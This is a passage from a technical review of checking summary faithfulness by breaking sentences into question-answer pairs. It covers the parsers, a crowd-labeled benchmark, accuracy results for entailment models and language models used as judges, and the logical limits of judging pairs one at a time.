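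The filter also affects how to read later results. Cattan and colleagues used pairs from this cleaned collection to test whether entailment models could judge them, but a fully automatic check would also have to handle faulty pairs.

A program could do some of the filtering if the parser gave a confidence score for each pair. The 2018 pipeline scored answers this way, and its users could lower the threshold when it was important not to miss anything. The 2022 parser gives no such scores, which Klein and colleagues call an essential limitation. The model assigns a probability to each word it writes, but that probability depends on everything earlier in the string, including any previous pairs, so it is difficult to work out a separate score for one pair.

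In a test on event nouns, Klein and colleagues found that pairs near the start of the string were more accurate than pairs near the end. Predicates with many arguments therefore tend to have more faulty pairs. The drop in accuracy was smaller when the training examples listed the pairs in the order in which their answers appear in the sentence. Klein and colleagues suggest that the model then learns to look for each new answer only in the part of the sentence after the previous one.

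### Asking a general-purpose model instead

A general-purpose language model can also write the pairs, without a special parser. Zhang and colleagues tried this on English news summaries with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Its unlabeled score was 41.5 with no examples in the prompt, 71.0 with one and 78.2 with five. The parser by Cattan and colleagues scored higher than GPT-4o in every setting. Zhang and colleagues note that this is unsurprising, because the parser had learned from pairs in a similar style. They didn't score whether the questions were about the right role, because their annotators had written questions freely and the usual scoring program works only with the template.

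Davidov, Slobodkin and colleagues (2026), in *Effective QA-driven Annotation of Predicate-Argument Relations Across Languages*, did score the questions, in Hebrew, Russian and French. No training data existed for these languages, so they produced it using the English parser by Cattan and colleagues. They translated sentences into English, ran the parser on the translations, and used word alignment to find the matching answers in the original sentences. They then translated the questions back, with an instruction to keep the original predicate. For each language, they trained a model with about 7 billion parameters on the resulting 80,000 to 102,000 pairs. GPT-4o, by contrast, received only a few examples in its prompt.

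The table shows the F1 scores. They aren't comparable with the English scores above because Davidov and colleagues required an overlap of at least 0.5 between answers.

| | Hebrew | Russian | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answers only | 66.3 | 67.9 | 63.2 |
| Trained models, answers only | 63.0 | 65.7 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o, answers and questions | 38.3 | 47.0 | 41.8 |
| Trained models, answers and questions | 51.7 | 58.1 | 57.2 |

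GPT-4o found the answers about as well as the trained models, with no statistically significant difference in any of the languages. It was worse at writing questions, by 11 to 15 points. Davidov and colleagues compared questions using a model that measures how similar two sentences are in meaning. Making this comparison stricter or more lenient barely changed the gap.

The comparison rejects many good questions. Davidov and colleagues looked at 50 Hebrew pairs whose answer matched but whose question didn't, and found half of them acceptable. Of the rest, 15 had the wrong predicate and 10 asked about the wrong role. The comparison may also favour the trained models somewhat. Annotators made the reference pairs by correcting the translated ones, so the reference questions resemble the training data in style, and a good question that GPT-4o words differently is more likely to be rejected.

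Davidov and colleagues traced most of the errors in their training data to the English parser, and relatively few to translation or word alignment. Of the 161 predicates they checked, only 4 were matched to the wrong word. Improving parsers for other languages therefore depends mainly on improving the English parser.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may well write better questions, but published tests of pair writing in English still seem to include nothing newer. Work on traditional role labels is more recent, and there too some researchers still build special parsers. Youm, Jones and Dorr (2026), in *Revisiting Semantic Role Labeling*, trained one partly because general language models often lack explicit constraints on the structure of their output. They report that their system runs ten times faster with about the same accuracy, which is useful when a check has to parse every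 sentence of every summary.

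## Facts that verb and noun questions leave out

Even a parser that found every argument of every verb and event noun would leave some facts without their own question-answer pair. In an example from Cattan and colleagues, the source says that John needs to repair his new red car after an accident, and the generated text says "John's blue car was damaged". The mistake appears in the pair "What was damaged? John's blue car". A judge who marks that pair unsupported rejects the damage, the owner and the colour together, although only the colour is wrong. Ideally, the sentence would produce two pairs, "What was damaged? John's car" and "What is blue? John's car", and only the second would fail.

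"Blue" gets no question because it is neither a verb nor an event noun. If the text had said "John's car is blue", the separate step for "is" statements would have produced the missing pair, so whether the fact gets a question depends on how the summary phrases it.

Whether an unsupported colour is detected also depends on how strict the judge is. If the judge reads "John's blue car" as merely identifying the car, as the annotators did with "A man who died of measles", the judge will accept the pair, and no other pair covers the colour.

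Other descriptions inside noun phrases cause the same difficulty. In the summary that mentioned "former London mayor Sadiq Khan", the whole phrase would answer a question about something Khan did, and no pair would include a question about who had been mayor. A wrong number of fugitives or a wrong owner of a car would also appear only inside an answer. This distorts the score too, because a wrong phrase that answers three questions can produce three unsupported pairs, while a phrase with three mistakes that answers one question produces only one.

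### Questions about adjectives

In *QA-Adj*, Pesahov, Klein and Dagan (2023) extended the question format to adjectives. They ask what the adjective describes, what that thing is compared with, what the description applies to, and how strong it is. One of their sentences gives the economist Galbraith's view that Keynesian economics was far more relevant than monetarist economics for tackling emerging crises. The four answers for "more relevant" are Keynesian economics, monetarist economics, tackling the crises, and "far".

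The example of John's car needs only the first kind of question, which is the easiest and makes up 81% of the 11,242 questions in the QA-Adj dataset. Crowd workers' agreement (F1) was 76 on what an adjective describes but only 30 to 41 on the other three kinds, so an expert had to check those answers. The parser also does best on the first kind, with F1 scores of 77 for the thing described, 63 for strength, 53 for what the description applies to and 41 for comparisons. Checking small samples by hand raised all four scores, but only to 52 for comparisons.

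An adjective question adds a pair without shortening the existing ones. The answer in "What was damaged? John's blue car" would still include "blue", so a strict judge would mark that pair unsupported along with "What is blue? John's car". The reader could see that the colour is wrong, but might still wonder whether the car was damaged.

Removing "blue" from the older answer would solve this, but a program can't safely remove every modifier. Pesahov and colleagues told annotators to keep any modifier needed to identify what the answer refers to, as in "the shiny necklace that her mother gave her", because without it the answer could refer to a different necklace. People find this hard to judge. In 50 answers that needed such a modifier, both annotators included it 26 times, only one did 16 times, and neither did 8 times.

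### Nine questions about nouns

*QA-Noun* (Tseytlin, Roit and colleagues, 2025) uses nine question templates to cover all nouns, including those that don't refer to events. Several examples in the table come from a sentence about David Bowie recording a song for his 1971 album *Hunky Dory*. The example for "kind" applies that template to the Welsh summary.

| Asks about | Template | Example |
|---|---|---|
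| Location | Where is the [noun]? | Where is the bridge? Paris |
| Time | When is the [noun]? | When is the album? 1971 |
| Quantity | How much / how many [noun]? | How many exhibitions? Numerous |
| Whole or group | What is the [noun] a part/member of? | What is the officer a member of? An army |
| Parts or members | What/who is a part/member of the [noun]? | What is a part of the album? A song called "Andy Warhol" |
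| Identity | What/who is the [noun]? | Who is the guy? Zhang Jizhong |
| Owner | Whose [noun]? | Whose album? Bowie |
| Kind | What kind of [noun]? | What kind of examination? Post-mortem |
| Another property | What is the [property] of the [noun]? | What is the size of the camp? 30-acre |

The last template, which annotators used most, lets them name the property, such as size, purpose or status. With these templates, "Who is the mayor? Sadiq Khan" would isolate the error about the mayor, and "What is the colour of the car? Blue" would isolate the error about John's car.

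The dataset covers 2,029 nouns in 1,686 sentences from Wikipedia and Wikinews. For the test data, two trained annotators wrote question-answer pairs separately and then agreed on a final set. When different teams of two annotated the same 90 nouns, their final answers agreed with an F1 of 72.8.

Tseytlin and colleagues checked whether the templates miss anything by comparing them with Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), in which experts draw the meaning of a sentence as a graph of concepts and labeled relations. For 40 nouns, the QA-Noun annotators found 89 of the 90 arguments in the AMR graphs. They also found 65 that AMR lacked, including 21 that the sentence only implied and 16 about membership. Only 4 of the 65 were mistakes, but some of the others would be awkward to check against a source, such as the answer that a team was "part of" a swearing-in ceremony.

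That comparison used pairs written by people, and the parser does much worse. Tseytlin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a fairly small language model. Of its answers, 49.7% matched the annotators', and it found 62.7% of the annotators' answers, for an F1 of 55.4. A model about 50 times larger, given only examples in its prompt, scored 57.0.

When the smaller model found the right answer, it often paired it with an unsuitable question. Two of the researchers checked 115 pairs with right answers and judged 58.5% of the questions suitable. Together, these figures suggest that only about three in ten of the parser's pairs have both a matching answer and a suitable question. The real share is probably somewhat higher, because automatic matching rejects some good answers.

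### What "130% higher granularity" means

According to Tseytlin and colleagues, noun and verb questions together give "over 130% higher granularity" than methods that prompt a language model to split a text into short claims. They compared their question-answer pairs with claims from two such methods, FActScore and R-ND, on 1,000 sentences from biographies. They counted the pairs or claims for each sentence, removed repeats, and used a GPT model to check which of the rest followed from the sentence. The table shows the averages per sentence.

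| Method | Generated | After removing repeats | Follow from the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 4.9 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| R-ND | 5.4 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Noun and verb questions | 14.1 | 7.2 | 4.8 |

The final count of 4.8 usable facts is 55% higher than FActScore's and 30% higher than R-ND's. The "130%" figure is the ratio of 4.8 to R-ND's count, not an increase of 130%. About half of the 4.8 come from nouns, so the noun questions add a lot. But the test only compares the question-answer pairs with the sentence they came from, so it doesn't measure whether they help find errors in a summary.

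### Cause, order, condition and contrast

Unlike a wrong colour, a wrong relation between two events may not appear in any pair. Cattan and colleagues compare "John missed the train and arrived late" with "John arrived late and missed the train". In the first, missing the train makes John late, and in the second, being late makes him miss the train, but both sentences produce the same pairs. If the source supports one version and the summary gives the other, every pair passes and the summary scores 100%.

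Verb questions can capture a relation that a sentence states explicitly, since the answer to a "why" or "when" question can be a whole clause. But "when" can ask about either a time or a condition. The train sentences also don't contain a word such as "because" or "after" that would make their relation explicit.

*QADiscourse* (Pyatkin, Klein and colleagues, 2020) uses questions written specifically for relations between events. Each question contains one event, the answer contains the other, and the question's opening words indicate the relation. The 17 openings are based on the categories of the Penn Discourse Treebank, a collection of news articles in which experts labeled such relations. The table shows some of the openings, with slightly shortened examples.

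| Relation | Openings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | What is the reason...? What is the result of...? | What is the reason there were no fare hikes announced? Fares had been increased last month |
| Order | After what...? Before what...? | After what was Frank Carlucci III named to the board? The death of William Sobey |
| Condition | In what case...? Unless what...? | In what case could it hit Hawaii? If it stays on its predicted path |
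| Contrast | Despite what...? What is contrasted with...? | What is contrasted with the hotel? More expensive Strasbourg accommodation |

In the example about John, the first sentence would give "What is the result of John missing the train? He arrived late", and the second would give "What is the result of John arriving late? He missed the train". A judge could use these pairs to tell the two sentences apart.

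However, a parser might not write either pair. Pyatkin and colleagues left out the treebank's "conjunction" category, which covers events joined only by a word like "and", because such a label doesn't seem to state a further fact. This category accounts for about 70% of the treebank's labels for joined verb phrases such as "missed the train and arrived late". Annotators could still write a question if they inferred a cause, and they sometimes did.

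Eleven trained workers wrote 16,613 question-answer pairs for 9,047 sentences. Reasons and results make up 36% of the pairs, but only 2% use "What is contrasted with", and 21 use "Unless what". The workers usually agreed on which parts of a sentence were related (F1 of 87), but they asked about the same relation in only 65% of the matching pairs.

The first QADiscourse parser scored an F1 of 83.7 for finding related parts, and named the right relation for 66.6% of those it matched. Klein and colleagues raised these figures to 85.6 and 73.3% with their T5 model. But the scoring, as Pyatkin and colleagues describe it, ignores which event is in the question and treats "reason" and "result" as one relation. A parser that swapped cause and effect would apparently lose no points, so these scores don't show whether either parser could tell the two train sentences apart.

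QADiscourse questions also lack an advantage of the verb template, which keeps other facts out of the question. For the Welsh summary, a parser might write "After what has an inquest been opened? A post-mortem examination failed to establish how he got the illness". The examination does come before the inquest, but the pair is still unsupported because the inquest hasn't opened and the examination was about the cause of death. A reader could easily conclude that the order of events was wrong.

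### Relations across sentences

QADiscourse covers only relations within a sentence, and its parser processes one sentence at a time. If a summary put John's late arrival and the missed train in separate sentences, the parser could not connect them. Pyatkin and colleagues left relations between sentences for later work.

The question format can also cover relations between two sentences. In *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023), annotators read two consecutive sentences, turned one into a question and used the other as the answer. People can write such question-answer pairs, but an automatic check would need a parser trained to do the same. The check would also have to decide which sentences to compare. A five-sentence biography has four pairs of neighbouring sentences but ten possible pairs in all, and many will have no relation worth checking.

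### The cost of more questions

More questions mean more work for the judge. The texts that Cattan and colleagues annotated average 6.3 pairs per sentence, whereas the noun and verb parsers that Tseytlin and colleagues used generated 14.1. The comparison is rough because the texts differ and Cattan and colleagues had already removed faulty pairs.

About half of the 14.1 pairs repeat others. For example, "When is the album?" and "What is the year of the album?" both have the answer 1971, and an adjective question and a noun question could both be about the colour of John's car. If a program keeps both pairs, one fact counts twice in the summary's score. Removing repeats requires another program, which can also make mistakes.

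Parser errors are a bigger problem. After removing repeats, Tseytlin and colleagues had 7.2 pairs per sentence, and a third of the pairs didn't follow from their sentence. If the source supported the whole sentence but none of those faulty pairs, the sentence would score only 67%. This estimate is pessimistic because some faulty pairs will happen to be true, and the GPT model may have rejected some good pairs for their stilted wording. Adding only the question about what an adjective describes would take less computation and probably be more reliable, and it would be enough for the blue car example.

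Another option is to attach the details to a main fact. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) represents a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and adds labeled details such as time, place, cause or sequence. A language model judges the fact with all its details and marks the parts that are wrong. On 157 biographies, scoring the details separately agreed more closely with human factuality scores than scoring each fact as a whole. Those human scores were overall percentages, so they don't show whether the method catches a wrong cause or order.

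None of the papers on QA-Adj, QA-Noun and QADiscourse tests whether the added questions help find unsupported content in summaries, and no later study appears to have done so. Cattan and colleagues suggest adding adjective and discourse questions once better parsers exist. Their annotations cannot show whether this would help, because they cover only question-answer pairs about verbs, event nouns and "is" statements. To test it, someone would first have to write and label the additional pairs for the same texts.

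## Judging whether the source supports each pair

After the parser writes the pairs and a person removes the faulty ones, someone has to compare each remaining pair with the source. Cattan and colleagues paid crowd workers to do this, then used the workers' labels to test whether models could do it instead.

### The two steps

Cattan and colleagues first had the workers look only at the answers. The workers marked each person, place or thing that appears as an answer "covered" if the source mentions or implies it, and "not covered" if it doesn't. In the Welsh example, "a man" is covered because the article names him as Gareth Colfer-Williams.

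If the source doesn't cover an answer, every pair containing that answer is unsupported, so the workers could skip those pairs. For example, if the Welsh summary had changed the man to a woman, marking "a woman" as not covered would have settled both "Who died? A woman" and "Who got something? A woman".

In the second step, the workers judged each remaining pair with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Their screen showed the source on the left and the summary on the right, with one predicate highlighted and all its pairs listed together, so a worker could find the passage about the man's death once and use it for both "Who died?" and "How someone died?". Cattan and colleagues encouraged the workers to write notes justifying their decisions, so that they would think harder. They also let the workers go back and change their answers from the first step.

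The procedure also separates extrinsic errors, which the first step catches, from intrinsic errors, which the second step catches. The separation is imperfect because the first step checks only the answers. If an article mentions a man and a hospital, and the summary says the man sued the hospital, both answers are covered. The lawsuit then counts as an intrinsic error even though it is not in the article.

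Judging each pair is slower than giving one verdict on the whole summary, but people who give a single verdict can miss local errors. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) examined summaries that annotators had labeled faithful as a whole. They reviewed 78 sentences that five language models had all flagged and found that 61 were unfaithful.

### The benchmark

The workers' labels form a benchmark of 3,098 pairs from three kinds of text.

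| Text | Source | Texts | Sentences | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | The news article | 74 | 74 | 693 |
| Biographies | The person's Wikipedia page | 36 | 229 | 1,109 |
| Search-engine answers | The web pages that the answer cites | 41 | 189 | 1,296 |

Cattan and colleagues took the texts from other researchers' collections, and the systems that wrote the texts are now old. BART and PEGASUS, which predate ChatGPT, wrote the news summaries. ChatGPT, its predecessor InstructGPT and the search service Perplexity wrote the biographies, and Perplexity and three competitors wrote the search answers. Newer models make fewer errors, and those errors may be subtler, so a judge that does well on these pairs could do worse on a summary written today.

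Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided its label. The workers had studied slides with worked examples and received personal feedback as they worked. Their agreement was high for this kind of task. A worker earned $1.50 for a news article with two summaries, $3.00 for a Wikipedia page with two biographies and $2.50 for one search answer. The benchmark cost about $640, or roughly 20 cents a pair, not counting training and the website's fees.

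Half of the benchmark is for adjusting prompts and thresholds, and the other half is for testing. The test half has only about 350 pairs from news summaries, so accuracy measured on them could easily be off by five points in either direction.

### The Welsh summary, pair by pair

The table shows ten of the pairs that Cattan and colleagues published for the Welsh summary, with their labels.

| Pair | Label | What the article reports |
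|---|---|---|
| Who died? A man | Supported | Colfer-Williams died at his home |
| How someone died? From measles | Unsupported | The cause of death is still unknown |
| What failed to do something? A post-mortem examination | Supported | The examination could not establish the main cause of death |
| What did something fail to do? To establish how he got the illness | Unsupported | It failed to establish something else |
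| What didn't something establish? How he got the illness | Unsupported | Nothing about how he caught measles |
| What did someone get? The illness; measles | Supported | Laboratory tests confirmed measles |
| What has been opened? An inquest into the death of a man | Unsupported | The inquest will open on Tuesday |
| Who was examined? A man who died of measles | Supported | The examination was of Colfer-Williams |
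| When was someone examined? Post-mortem | Supported | The examination followed his death |
| Why was someone examined? To establish how he got the illness | Unsupported | The aim was to find the cause of death |

The summary's three mistakes lead to five unsupported pairs. The wrong cause of death and the wrong tense for the inquest each lead to one. The mistake about the examination leads to the other three, because "failed", "establish" and "examination" each have a pair with the same wrong phrase in the answer. Someone correcting the summary would need to change that phrase only once.

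The pair about what something "didn't establish" is harder to judge than the others. Its literal meaning is only that something did not establish how the man caught measles. A judge who reads it that way might accept the pair, because the article doesn't report that anything established this. The workers' label makes more sense if the pair implies that somebody tried to find out, since nothing in the article suggests that anyone did.

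### Errors inside an answer

The workers accepted "Who was examined? A man who died of measles", although the article doesn't say he died of measles. They rejected a separate pair about the cause of death. If they had also rejected the pair about the examination, one mistake would have counted twice, and a reader might have thought that the examination never took place or that somebody else was examined.

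But accepting this pair is safe only if the parser has also written the pair about the cause of death. In their own example, Cattan and colleagues instead expect the pair "What was damaged? John's blue car" to fail, although the phrase identifies the right car just as well as "a man who died of measles" identifies the right man.

Both examples would fit a rule that a judge should ignore a detail inside an answer if another pair covers it, and otherwise take the detail into account. The colour of the car has no pair of its own, so it would count against the answer. Neither the definition of support that Cattan and colleagues published nor their prompt for language models includes this rule. A model that sees one pair at a time couldn't apply the rule even if the prompt included it, because it isn't shown the other pairs. If the model rejects the pair about the examination because of the false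 cause of death in its answer, the benchmark counts this as an error. Cattan and colleagues don't report how many accepted answers contain an unsupported detail, so it is unclear how much this lowers the models' scores.

Conversely, the answer in an unsupported pair can contain a true statement. "How he got the illness" implies that the man had the illness, which is correct. A reader who sees this phrase flagged three times could wrongly conclude that he never had measles. The supported pair "What did someone get? The illness; measles" prevents this mistake if the reader sees the supported pairs as well as the unsupported ones.

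### Models as judges

Cattan and colleagues gave each entailment model the source as the premise (the supporting text). The hypothesis (the text to be supported) was the question followed by its answer, such as "How someone died? From measles". Most of the models they tested give a probability that the source supports the pair, and the pair counted as supported if that probability was at least 0.5.

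Three of the models specialize in entailment. TRUE was trained on existing collections of entailment examples, TrueTeacher on summaries labeled by a language model, and MiniCheck on artificial examples made with GPT-4. The others are general-purpose language models. Their prompt contained instructions, the source and one pair, and asked for only "Yes" or "No". The score was the probability that the first word would be "Yes". GPT-4o didn't provide probabilities, so only its "Yes" or "No" answers were used. Unlike the workers, the models weren't given the summary.

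The main measure is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (supported pairs accepted / all supported pairs + unsupported pairs rejected / all unsupported pairs)

A model that accepted every pair would score 50%, even if almost all the pairs were supported. The table also gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which doesn't depend on a threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen supported pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unsupported one. All figures are percentages.

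| Model | Balanced accuracy, news | Balanced accuracy, biographies | Balanced accuracy, search answers | AUC, news | AUC, biographies | AUC, search answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUE (11 billion parameters) | 61.4 | 72.5 | 68.5 | 72.1 | 88.8 | 79.1 |
| TrueTeacher (11 billion) | 68.9 | 71.7 | 57.8 | 82.1 | 88.7 | 80.5 |
| MiniCheck (0.77 billion) | 70.4 | 78.0 | 76.3 | 80.8 | 87.3 | 83.4 |
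| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0 | 78.0 | 77.1 | 82.5 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72.3 | 75.2 | 71.6 | 85.2 | 90.4 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7 | 82.4 | 79.2 | – | – | – |

GPT-4o had the highest balanced accuracy on all three sets. MiniCheck was the best of the specialized models, although the other two are about 14 times its size.

Some of these differences come from the threshold. TrueTeacher's balanced accuracy on search answers is 57.8%, not far above guessing, but its AUC is 80.5%. It usually gives supported pairs higher scores than unsupported ones, so a threshold other than 0.5 would separate them better. The same is true of Gemma 2 27B, which has a higher AUC than the 9B model on biographies but a lower balanced accuracy.

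A fixed threshold can also lead different models to make opposite errors. In the first version of their paper, Cattan and colleagues reported how well models found unsupported pairs in news summaries, using a prompt without worked examples. Of the pairs Gemma 2 9B flagged, 83% were unsupported, but it caught only 40% of all the unsupported pairs. TRUE caught 93% of them, but fewer than half of the pairs it flagged were unsupported. Most of the models tested, like Gemma, accepted pairs too readily. Cattan and colleagues advised users to adjust the threshold instead of relying on the default.

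Biographies were the easiest set for GPT-4o. Cattan and colleagues attribute this to pairs that make simple "is" statements, such as "Who is an actress? Roselyn Sanchez". GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 89% on these pairs and 81% on the other pairs from biographies. Since 81% is higher than its scores on news and search answers, the "is" statements explain only part of the difference.

### Questions or statements

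Entailment models normally compare a text with a statement, so rewriting each pair as a statement might improve their judgments. Cattan and colleagues tested this by having Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, turn pairs such as "Who ate something? John" into statements such as "John ate something". Gemma 2 9B then judged the statements.

| Balanced accuracy of Gemma 2 9B | Pairs | Statements | Change |
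|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 70.0 | 63.7 | −6.3 |
| Biographies | 78.0 | 74.7 | −3.3 |
| Search answers | 77.1 | 73.4 | −3.7 |

Accuracy fell on all three sets. Cattan and colleagues suggest that the question format helps because it separates the predicate from the argument and because words such as "who" and "where" give the model extra information about the argument's role.

Another possible explanation is that the small model rewrote some pairs badly. A statement that changes the meaning of its pair can deserve a different label, and the larger model would then lose points for a correct judgment. Cattan and colleagues don't report checking the statements. Repeating the test with statements written by people would show whether the format matters. For now, the test is a reason not to add an automatic rewriting step, but it doesn't show that models are more accurate with questions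 than with well-written statements.

### Newer judges

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and no one appears to have published results for newer models on the same pairs. The closest recent evidence comes from LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of 29,320 whole claims and sentences from 11 collections, each with a source and a human label. *ThinknCheck* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 75.9% for GPT-4o on this benchmark. In *GauntletScore* (2026), Hobbs and Hinson list the best published results as of November 2026, and the highest average is about 79.5%. Their own company's system, which combines three models, has the same score. The leading systems score between 75% and 79% on one-sentence news summaries like those in the pair benchmark.

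These scores have risen more slowly than language models' performance in other areas, perhaps partly because some of the human labels are wrong. *Averaging Bias* reviewed 644 examples of two or more sentences from LLM-AggreFact, excluding one large news collection. In 40% of the examples that people had labeled faithful, all five language models flagged at least one sentence, and 22 of the 28 flagged sentences that an annotator checked were unfaithful. A judge loses points for correctly flagging a mislabeled example. The pair benchmark should have less of this problem, because the workers had to consider each relation separately.

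Newer models might also do better on pairs if they could reason before answering. *ThinknCheck* describes a model with one billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. The model scored 78.1% on LLM-AggreFact, while a version trained without the reasoning scored 57.5%. Cattan and colleagues prompted their models to answer only "Yes" or "No", so their results don't show how the same models would do if they could reason first. A large general-purpose model would probably gain less than such a small one, but the experiment would be easy to run on the existing pairs.

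### What the accuracy means in use

GPT-4o reached a balanced accuracy of 75.7% on news summaries. At that accuracy, it can still produce more false alarms than correct warnings. The table illustrates this for 100 pairs, using assumed numbers of unsupported pairs.

| Assumed unsupported pairs | Assumed judge | Errors flagged | Errors missed | Correct pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Right on 75.7% of both kinds | 11 | 4 | 21 |
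| 15 | Lenient: accepts 89% of supported pairs, catches 67% of unsupported ones | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| 15 | Strict: accepts 67% of supported pairs, catches 89% of unsupported ones | 13 | 2 | 28 |
| 5 | Right on 75.7% of both kinds | 4 | 1 | 23 |

In the first row, the judge flags 32 pairs, and about two-thirds of the flags are wrong. The flags could still help an editor, who would find 11 of the 15 errors by checking a third of the pairs. They would be less suitable for warning ordinary readers, who may start to ignore them.

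The lenient and strict judges have the same balanced accuracy, 78%, but the strict one raises three times as many false alarms to catch three more errors. The lenient judge's rates are those Hobbs and Hinson found for two of the models in their system, and the strict judge's rates reverse them. Which judge is better depends on whether a missed error is worse than an unnecessary check.

The last row represents better summaries, with only 5 unsupported pairs. Here the same judge raises almost six false alarms for every error it finds. It would rarely leave even an error-free summary unflagged. The news summaries in the benchmark average about nine pairs each, so the judge would wrongly flag about two pairs in a typical summary with no errors.

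The parser's errors would also affect a fully automatic check, but the benchmark's accuracy figures don't include them. If the parser missed a quarter of the relations, as the audit of the 2022 parser suggested, and the judge caught 75.7% of the errors in the rest, together they would find about 57% of the errors. The newer parser probably misses fewer relations, which would raise that figure, but without the manual filter its faulty pairs would cause more false alarms.

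## What is lost when pairs are judged separately

Even a perfect parser and a perfect judge would let some unfaithful summaries pass, because splitting a sentence into question-answer pairs discards the information that all the participants belong to the same event.

Suppose an article reports that Anna sued Ben and that Carl sued Dora, and a summary reads "Anna sued Dora". The parser correctly produces the pairs "Who sued someone? Anna" and "Who did someone sue? Dora". The article supports the first pair because Anna sued Ben, and the second because Carl sued Dora. The summary scores 100%, although the article reports no lawsuit between Anna and Dora.

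### Why the inference works in only one direction

In event notation, the summary means:

∃e [Suing(e) ∧ Agent(e, Anna) ∧ Patient(e, Dora)]

The two pairs mean:

∃e ∃x [Suing(e) ∧ Agent(e, Anna) ∧ Patient(e, x)]

∃e ∃x [Suing(e) ∧ Agent(e, x) ∧ Patient(e, Dora)]

The summary entails both pairs, because each pair only leaves one participant unnamed. But the pairs don't entail the summary. In the article, Anna's lawsuit makes the first pair true and Carl's makes the second true, but no lawsuit is between Anna and Dora. Each pair is true if some event matches it, and the two events can be different. More pairs wouldn't help, since "When did someone sue someone? In March" could be true of a third lawsuit.

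An unsupported pair proves an error if the sentence is a plain affirmative one, the parser has read it correctly and the judge is right. Even then, a full set of supported pairs doesn't prove that the sentence is faithful.

This kind of mistake can only happen when the source describes at least two events of the same kind. If the article reported only one lawsuit, two correct pairs would both describe that lawsuit, and the summary would have the right participants. Court reports, sports results and biographies that list several jobs or prizes offer more chances for a mix-up than a short report of one accident.

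The judging prompt that Cattan and colleagues published also lets "someone" refer to anybody. In the prompt's football example, the check can still catch a summary that names PSG as the winner, because PSG won nothing in the article. But if the article also mentioned PSG's victory in the French Cup, "Who won something? PSG" would be supported too, and "PSG won the Champions League" would pass the check.

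The crowd workers seem to have read at least some pairs in the same way. In the Welsh example, they accepted "What failed to do something? A post-mortem examination", although the article and the summary differ on what the examination failed to do.

### Negation

Dropping a participant weakens an affirmative statement but can strengthen a negated one. "Anna did not sue Dora" leaves open whether Anna sued anyone else. The parser would turn it into "Who didn't sue someone? Anna", which a judge could take to mean that Anna sued nobody.

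Suppose the article reports that Anna sued Ben but not Dora, and that Carl sued Dora. The summary "Anna did not sue Dora" is then correct. The table shows two ways to read each of the summary's question-answer pairs.

| Pair | "Someone" as anyone at all | "Someone" as some particular person |
|---|---|---|
| Who didn't sue someone? Anna | Anna sued nobody (false) | There is a person Anna didn't sue (true) |
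| Who didn't someone sue? Dora | Nobody sued Dora (false) | There is a person who didn't sue Dora (true) |

Under the first reading, a correct summary produces two unsupported pairs, so an unsupported pair is no longer proof of an error. Under the second, the pairs follow from the sentence but give almost no information, since there is nearly always somebody Anna hasn't sued. Even if the article reported that Anna did sue Dora, a judge could accept both pairs and pass a summary in which she didn't.

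Neither reading fits all the labels for the Welsh summary. Accepting "What didn't establish something? A post-mortem examination" fits the second reading, but rejecting "What didn't something establish? How he got the illness" doesn't. The prompt for language models has no rule for negated pairs.

Negation can also be part of an answer. "No resident sued the city" would give the pair "Who sued someone? No resident", which is false if a resident sued a neighbour.

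### Tense, possibility and attribution

The auxiliary preserves a verb's tense, as in the pair about the Welsh inquest, but event nouns have no tense, so the parser has to infer it. From "Dora called for the dismissal of Carl", it should produce something like "Who might be dismissed? Carl". "Who was dismissed?" would imply a dismissal that the summary doesn't report.

A question's auxiliary slot can hold "might" but not "reportedly" or "almost". "Anna almost won the case" could therefore produce "What did someone win? The case", which doesn't follow from the sentence. Removing "almost" or a condition such as "if the court agrees" can make a true statement false, whereas removing a phrase like "in the kitchen" leaves it true.

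In an example from Liu and colleagues, a sentence says that as of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding its overseas departments. A method that splits the sentence into simple facts produces "France has a population of 64.5 million", which a source that includes the overseas departments would contradict. Dropping a date can cause the same problem when a fact changes over time. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a checking system that raised false alarms because it compared undated facts from different periods.

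Attribution is harder to preserve because it usually has a verb of its own. "Police say Carl stole the car" would produce these pairs:

- Who says something? Police
- What does someone say? Carl stole the car
- Who stole something? Carl
- What did someone steal? The car

The last two pairs present the theft as a fact. Suppose the article, like the summary, only reports what the police say. A strict judge will reject "Who stole something? Carl", although the summary is faithful. A lenient judge will accept it, but will also accept it when the summary reads "Carl stole the car", which isn't faithful. Since both summaries produce the same pair, a judge who sees only the article and the pair can't give the right verdict on both.

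Judging pairs separately can also miss a statement attributed to the wrong person. Suppose a summary says that police said Carl stole the car, but in the article a witness accused Carl and the police only appealed for information. The article still supports both "Who says something? Police" and "What does someone say? Carl stole the car". As in the Anna example, the two pairs are supported by different events, here two acts of speaking instead of two lawsuits.

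### Pronouns

The parser reads one sentence at a time and copies its answers from that sentence, so "She later sued Dora" gives "Who sued someone? She". The crowd workers could check the rest of the summary to see who "she" was, but the language models received only the article and the pair, and might have accepted the pair if any woman in the article had sued somebody. Phrases such as "the company" and "the following year" also depend on earlier sentences.

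This matters less for one-sentence news summaries, where a pronoun and the noun it refers to are often in the same sentence, like "he" and "a man" in the Welsh summary. The biographies in the benchmark average about six sentences and the search answers about five. GPT-4o still did best on the biographies, perhaps because "he" or "she" in a biography nearly always refers to the person it is about. A summary about two women would be a better test, because "she" could refer to either.

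Claim-based methods have the same problem. In an example from *CREDENCE* (2026), a program splits a sentence about Albert Einstein in two, and the second half becomes "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921". A rule then flags the missing name, and another step inserts it.

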